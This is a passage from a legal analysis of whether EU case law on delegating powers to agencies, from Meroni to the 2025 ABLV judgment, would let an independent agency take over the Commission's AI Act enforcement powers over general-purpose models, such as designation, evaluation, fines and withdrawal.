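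Of the three readings of the 2014 ruling, this judgment least supports the claim that a new doctrine had replaced *Meroni*. The Grand Chamber restated the 1958 test at length and presented the short-selling ruling as a case that had "recalled" it. It is harder to choose between the other two readings, that the 2014 ruling "relaxed" *Meroni* or "preserved" it. The CJEU's digest describes the SRB as having a "wide margin of discretion" over whether and how to resolve a bank, and then explains that criteria and conditions limit it. In 1958 the High Authority could not hand over a wide margin of discretion. It now seems that an agency may have one if the limits are good enough or an institution takes the final decision. The SRB had both, so the Court did not have to say whether the limits were enough by themselves.

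### ABLV: a decision the agency can take alone

The Court came closer to answering that in *ABLV Bank v SRB*. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to designate ABLV, a Latvian bank, as an institution of "primary money laundering concern". ABLV could then no longer make payments in dollars, and ten days later the ECB found that it was failing or likely to fail. The SRB agreed, but decided the same day that resolving the bank was not necessary in the public interest. Nobody asked the Commission to endorse this decision. ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to take a formal decision not to resolve a bank.

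Budinska, in *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine*, saw ABLV's appeal as a chance to learn more about when an agency may hold discretionary powers. The Grand Chamber dismissed the appeal on 11 December 2025.

According to the CJEU's digest, much of the Court's reasoning concerns the wording and purpose of the regulation, which requires endorsement for a resolution scheme but does not provide for it when the SRB adopts none. A formal decision also tells national authorities how the procedure ended. The Court then considered whether *Meroni* or *Commission v SRB* prevented the SRB from making that decision alone. It held that the 2024 findings applied only to resolution schemes and did not mean that the SRB could never adopt a binding act alone.

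It saw two differences between adopting a scheme and refusing one. To refuse, the SRB only has to find that one condition for resolution is missing. It does not have to choose the tools, which would require balancing objectives and interests, so its discretion is narrower and objective criteria limit it. A refusal also imposes no concrete measures and commits no money, and its "sole effect" is to end the resolution procedure.

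Single Resolution Board chair Dominique Laboureix welcomed the confirmation that the agency could refuse resolution "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

Both of the Court's distinctions are open to doubt. ABLV failed the public-interest condition, which itself involves weighing objectives of equal rank. Under the regulation's preamble, that assessment is important enough for the Council to exercise "effective control" over it. But the Council can do so only when the SRB finds that resolution is in the public interest.

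The "sole effect" of a refusal can also be severe. In June 2025 the General Court (2025) found that the opening of winding-up proceedings under Austrian law was the "direct consequence" of the SRB's 2022 refusal to resolve Sberbank Europe, a Russian-owned Austrian bank. The Austrian regulator had immediately appointed a government commissioner and stopped the bank from doing business. The two judgments are compatible if one separates what the SRB orders from what happens next, because the SRB did not itself order the liquidation.

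The Court made little use of the short-selling ruling in *ABLV*. It relied on *Meroni* and *Commission v SRB*, and the digest mentions the 2014 judgment only in a "see also" footnote. The approach is still recognisably the same, since an agency may take a binding decision alone when objective criteria limit its judgement.

### Two lawful designs

An agency can make binding decisions on its own if legislation sets criteria and conditions that a court can check. ESMA's short-selling orders and the SRB's refusals work this way, and the agency has to defend them in court. If a decision requires the agency to balance the main objectives of a policy, the endorsement model is safer, as long as the Commission can change the content of what the agency proposes. A company that challenges the decision then sues the Commission. This model has a considerable drawback for anyone who wants a regulator independent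 of the Commission, because the Commission keeps the last word.

Simoncini, who published her 2025 paper before the *ABLV* judgment, argues that the Court has not said when each design is required. She writes that the choice should depend on how much discretion is involved, but this leads back to the old question of what kind of discretion an agency may have. She wants the Court to stop classifying powers as political or technical, because complex technical assessments can also involve value judgements. In her view, an agency could exercise discretion as long as the legislature had already set the priorities and made the policy choices. Legislation would then have to specify, for each procedure, which responsibilities belong to the agency and which to the institution.

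*ABLV* partly answers the question by pointing to the breadth of the judgement, the need to balance objectives, and whether the decision imposes measures or spends money. But these factors do not provide a rule. ESMA needs no endorsement from the Commission to ban short selling, even though a ban imposes a concrete measure on every trader it covers and ESMA has to weigh the threat to markets against the damage the ban might do to them.

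## Which AI enforcement powers an agency could hold

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers that range from asking for a document to taking a model off the market. Some leave much more room for judgement than others, so the limits the Court applied to ESMA and the Single Resolution Board (SRB) would not affect every power equally.

### What the Commission can do now

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the consolidated AI Act, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

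Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument if it is not well enough supported. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold by applying criteria in an annex to the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The developer of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

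An investigation can start with a complaint or an alert. Article 89 lets companies that build on someone else's model complain to the Commission about its developer, and Article 90 lets the scientific panel send alerts. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, evaluators may get access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the same levels of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

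Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All these powers concern models. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended central enforcement to many of the AI systems built on them. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as with a chatbot from a company that trained its own model. The Office is also responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems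 that share a developer with their model, including systems that police forces or banks provide and AI in many regulated products.

For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, powers that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over model developers. It can also make a company's promises legally binding, find a breach, impose fines, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. Before it bans, restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the national authorities concerned.

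The Omnibus names the AI Office as the holder of these powers, but under Article 3(47) of the AI Act, references to the AI Office mean the Commission. In law, the Commission therefore imposes the fine, and this does not involve the kind of delegation within an institution that the Court reviewed in *Tralli*.

The Omnibus did not change Article 112, which requires the Commission to review the whole arrangement. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether to upgrade it. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must assess "the possible need for a Union agency" to fix any shortcomings in enforcement, which means judging whether it should lose its own powers. By 2 August 2031 it must assess enforcement again, and may propose an agency alongside that assessment.

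### Bruegel's case for an agency, though not yet for AI

*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, is one of the few works to apply the short-selling ruling to the AI Act. Bruegel considers whether the Commission should hand over to an agency its powers under the AI Act; the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms' market power; and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers harmful content and other risks on online platforms. It recommends an agency only for the DSA.

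The brief's main argument for independence is political. The United States has threatened to retaliate against EU enforcement, and the Commission also handles trade, so it has a reason to go easy on American companies. It may equally be tempted to be too hard on them to help European rivals. In Bruegel's simple game model, the EU gains from enforcing its rules but would lose more in a trade war, so the Commission's best choice is not to enforce if the United States can credibly threaten one. An agency that cares only about enforcement would enforce anyway, and retaliation would then cost the United States money without stopping enforcement.

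The argument is plausible, but even if the Commission could not drop a case, the United States could still gain by pressing the EU to change the law. Bruegel also concedes that there is no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced any of the three laws wrongly.

Bruegel, citing Simoncini, argues that the 2014 ruling "confirmed Meroni but significantly relaxed its restrictions". This is a respectable reading, but the brief also says that *Meroni* has been "superseded", which is hard to reconcile with the Court having confirmed it. The brief does not discuss *Commission v SRB*, the 2024 judgment that restated the ban on broad discretion in terms that make "superseded" untenable. It also omits *ABLV*, which the Court decided three months before Bruegel published. That judgment would have helped Bruegel's argument, because it allowed an agency to take a binding decision without the Commission's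 approval.

Bruegel cites existing agencies with strong powers as practical evidence. ESMA directly supervises credit rating agencies and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades, and it can investigate and fine them. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU created in June 2024, will do the same for 40 complex cross-border financial groups. Its Executive Board has a chair and five independent full-time members, and the chair can be dismissed only in cases such as serious misconduct. AMLA will have just over 400 staff and charge fees to the firms it supervises.

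AMLA is a good model for how an AI agency might be organised, but it is weaker evidence that such an agency would be lawful. The Parliament and the Council evidently thought AMLA's powers were lawful, but they thought the same about Article 28, and the Advocate General still advised the Court to annul it. AMLA will not be fully operational until about 2028, so its supervision has had little chance to produce a test case. Charging fees would also need new legislation, because the AI Act does not charge developers of general-purpose models for supervision, although the Omnibus lets the AI Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems.

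Bruegel argues that an AI agency would face less legal risk than one enforcing the DMA. The DMA's enforcement powers resemble the Commission's competition powers, which come from the Treaty itself. The AI Act is mainly a product law, and Bruegel calls checking that a product meets its requirements "a function that has little discretion".

This describes much of the Act fairly, but other passages in the brief undermine it for the rules on the most advanced models. A few pages earlier, Bruegel writes that the Commission exercises its discretion "most prominently" when it decides whom to supervise, and gives general-purpose AI models as one example. It adds that judging whether a company has done enough about systemic risks "is complex and may involve some subjectivity". In a footnote to the product-law argument, it also acknowledges that the duty to reduce systemic risk may involve some discretion.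 That duty applies to the models whose developers a strong agency would most want to control.

Palumbo (2025) goes much further in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, arguing that systemic-risk decisions under the AI Act and the DSA are inherently political. Someone has to decide what protecting "civic discourse" or public security requires, although the legislation does not define these values, and then weigh them against fundamental rights. Palumbo cites *Meroni* and the short-selling ruling for the principle that the legislature must make such choices itself. He criticizes the discretion that the two laws give to companies and the Commission, and does not discuss an agency. But if the Commission already has too much discretion, an agency with the same powers would be in a worse legal position, because it would not be an institution established by the Treaties.

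Palumbo's argument fits some risks better than others. Reasonable people disagree about what healthy civic discourse looks like, and an agency that enforced its own view would be making policy. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help people build biological weapons, but enforcing even that rule requires some judgement. If tests show that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, someone must still decide whether that is often enough to justify delaying a useful model. Bruegel may still be right that the AI Act is legally safer than the DMA. But that is only a comparison, and it does not mean an agency could take over every power in the Act.

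Bruegel advises against creating an AI agency now, for reasons that have little to do with *Meroni*. It thinks the law is too unstable. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the legislature added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. By November 2025 the Commission was already proposing amendments. AI Office staff help draft such proposals, and Bruegel fears that the drafting would suffer if they left for an agency. The Omnibus, adopted four months after the brief, supports the point about instability. It also gave the Office more to enforce, so political pressure would do more harm if it did distort enforcement.

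Pavlidis (2025) sees less reason to wait. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, he considers whether the EU still needs a stronger supranational body now that it has the AI Office. He explores how such a body could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and help the EU cooperate internationally, and argues that it would serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty. The abstract presents this as a policy case and does not mention the limits on delegation.

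### Withdrawing a model: a comparison with Article 28

Suppose evaluators find that a widely used model can help people break into hospital networks, the developer's fix only partly works, and the enforcer wants the model off the market. If an agency took over the Commission's Article 93 power unchanged, that power would look quite different from the one the Court upheld in 2014.

| | ESMA's short-selling orders (Article 28) | Withdrawal of a model (Article 93) |
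|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities have not adequately addressed | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" |
| **Criteria** | Effect on the threat, risk of regulatory arbitrage, harm to market efficiency | None listed |
| **Consultation** | ESMA consults the European Systemic Risk Board and notifies national authorities | None required, though the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer |
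| **Duration** | Three months, renewable | No limit stated |
| **Review** | ESMA reassesses before each renewal, and the EU courts can review the order | No scheduled reassessment, but the EU courts can review the decision |

The two powers are alike only in being subject to judicial review. Recital 169 of the AI Act confirms that the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, and an agency's decisions would also be open to challenge. But the 2014 judgment also required powers to be precisely delineated, and without that a court lacks criteria for reviewing a decision.

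Article 93 sets a stricter condition for a milder measure. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The clause on withdrawal does not include this condition. A court might well read something similar into it, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate. That would help the developer in an individual case, but it would probably not save the agency's power as a whole, since proportionality binds every EU body and does little to define what this one may do.

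In the hospital example, the agency would have to weigh the danger of attacks against the loss to everyone who uses the model lawfully, perhaps including the hospitals' own security staff. Article 93 gives no guidance on how to do this, which leaves the agency with close to the kind of discretion that the Grand Chamber ruled out in 2024. Unless Article 93 is amended, the power it grants would therefore be the riskiest of the individual enforcement powers to transfer. No court has ruled on an AI agency, so this conclusion is an inference from the case law.

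The legislature could fix most of the problem by copying the limits in Article 28. It could allow orders only when there is a serious cross-border risk and milder measures have failed, list the factors the agency must consider, require the agency to consult the AI Board and the scientific panel, and let each order expire after a few months. Article 114 should cause little trouble, because the Court has already accepted that it allows individual measures on specific products.

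The endorsement model would be legally safer, but it may defeat the purpose of an independent agency. Bruegel cites research on competition authorities that found that independence improves enforcement, but that the effect disappears when governments keep some political control.

Under the July implementing regulation, the Commission can issue an emergency order to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. There must be an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These conditions are much stricter than those in Article 93, although the provision sets no time limit. The Commission also wrote these rules for itself. An agency could hardly do the same, because the Court approved ESMA's powers on the basis of limits that the legislature had set. It would be much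 safer legally to set the conditions for an agency's emergency orders in the AI Act itself.

### Sorting the remaining powers

Requests for documents are the easiest power to transfer, because an agency that asks for a safety report is not making economic policy. Under Article 91, a request must be necessary to assess compliance or, if made on behalf of the scientific panel, necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. It must also state its purpose and legal basis. The inspections that the Omnibus allows are more intrusive, but that power could probably be transferred too. Where national law requires it, a judge must authorise entry and check that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive.

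An agency could probably also hold the power to evaluate models. Access to a model's weights is far more intrusive than a request for a report, but this mainly raises questions of proportionality and trade secret protection, while *Meroni* limits an agency's freedom to make policy. Article 92 specifies when an evaluation may take place, and the implementing regulation requires the access to suit the evaluation's objectives. Evaluators must still decide which dangers to test for and how hard to try to make the model misbehave. These choices can involve value judgements, but an evaluation does not by itself require the developer to change anything.

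Fines are harder to classify. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million, and Article 101 gives fairly general criteria for setting the amount within that cap: the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made. However, the developer receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond. The Court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, which is a stronger check than the ordinary review of ESMA's short-selling orders. Bruegel thinks fines could count as technical if well-defined criteria limit them, and the present criteria may be enough.

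Fining a developer for handing over a document late involves a simple question, but fining it for inadequate measures against systemic risk can involve the kind of question that worries Palumbo, even if the fine is called technical. Bruegel's blueprint for the DSA would give the Commission the final word on the broad principles for judging risk measures and have the agency set and apply the technical metrics. In AI, the Commission might decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the agency to determine whether a model exceeds that level.

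For models above the computing threshold, an agency would mostly check arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has high impact capabilities. The developer would bear the burden of proving that its model was an exception, and the agency would only have to decide whether it had done so. An agency could almost certainly do this alone.

For models below the threshold, the agency would need to judge whether they are as capable or influential as those above it. The annex supplies criteria, and comparing capabilities does not in itself require a choice between conflicting objectives. The decision therefore resembles the SRB's refusal to resolve ABLV, which the Court allowed the SRB to make alone. Unlike that refusal, a designation imposes new duties on a company. An agency could probably hold the power to designate models if the criteria were detailed enough.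 Bruegel's DSA blueprint suggests a more cautious option, in which the Commission would keep the power to designate platforms.

The Commission changes the threshold itself by delegated act under Article 290 TFEU. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, for example, would remove the presumption for all models trained with an amount of compute between those figures. The short-selling ruling let agencies hold some powers outside Article 290, but it did not say that they may adopt delegated acts, which the Treaty assigns to the Commission. Under the AI Act, the Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act within three months or revoke the Commission's power to adopt them, and an agency that changed the threshold itself would escape those controls. The same applies to changes in the annex that governs the designation of models below the threshold. An AI agency could still draft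 the amendments for the Commission to adopt, as ESMA does with technical standards for financial markets.
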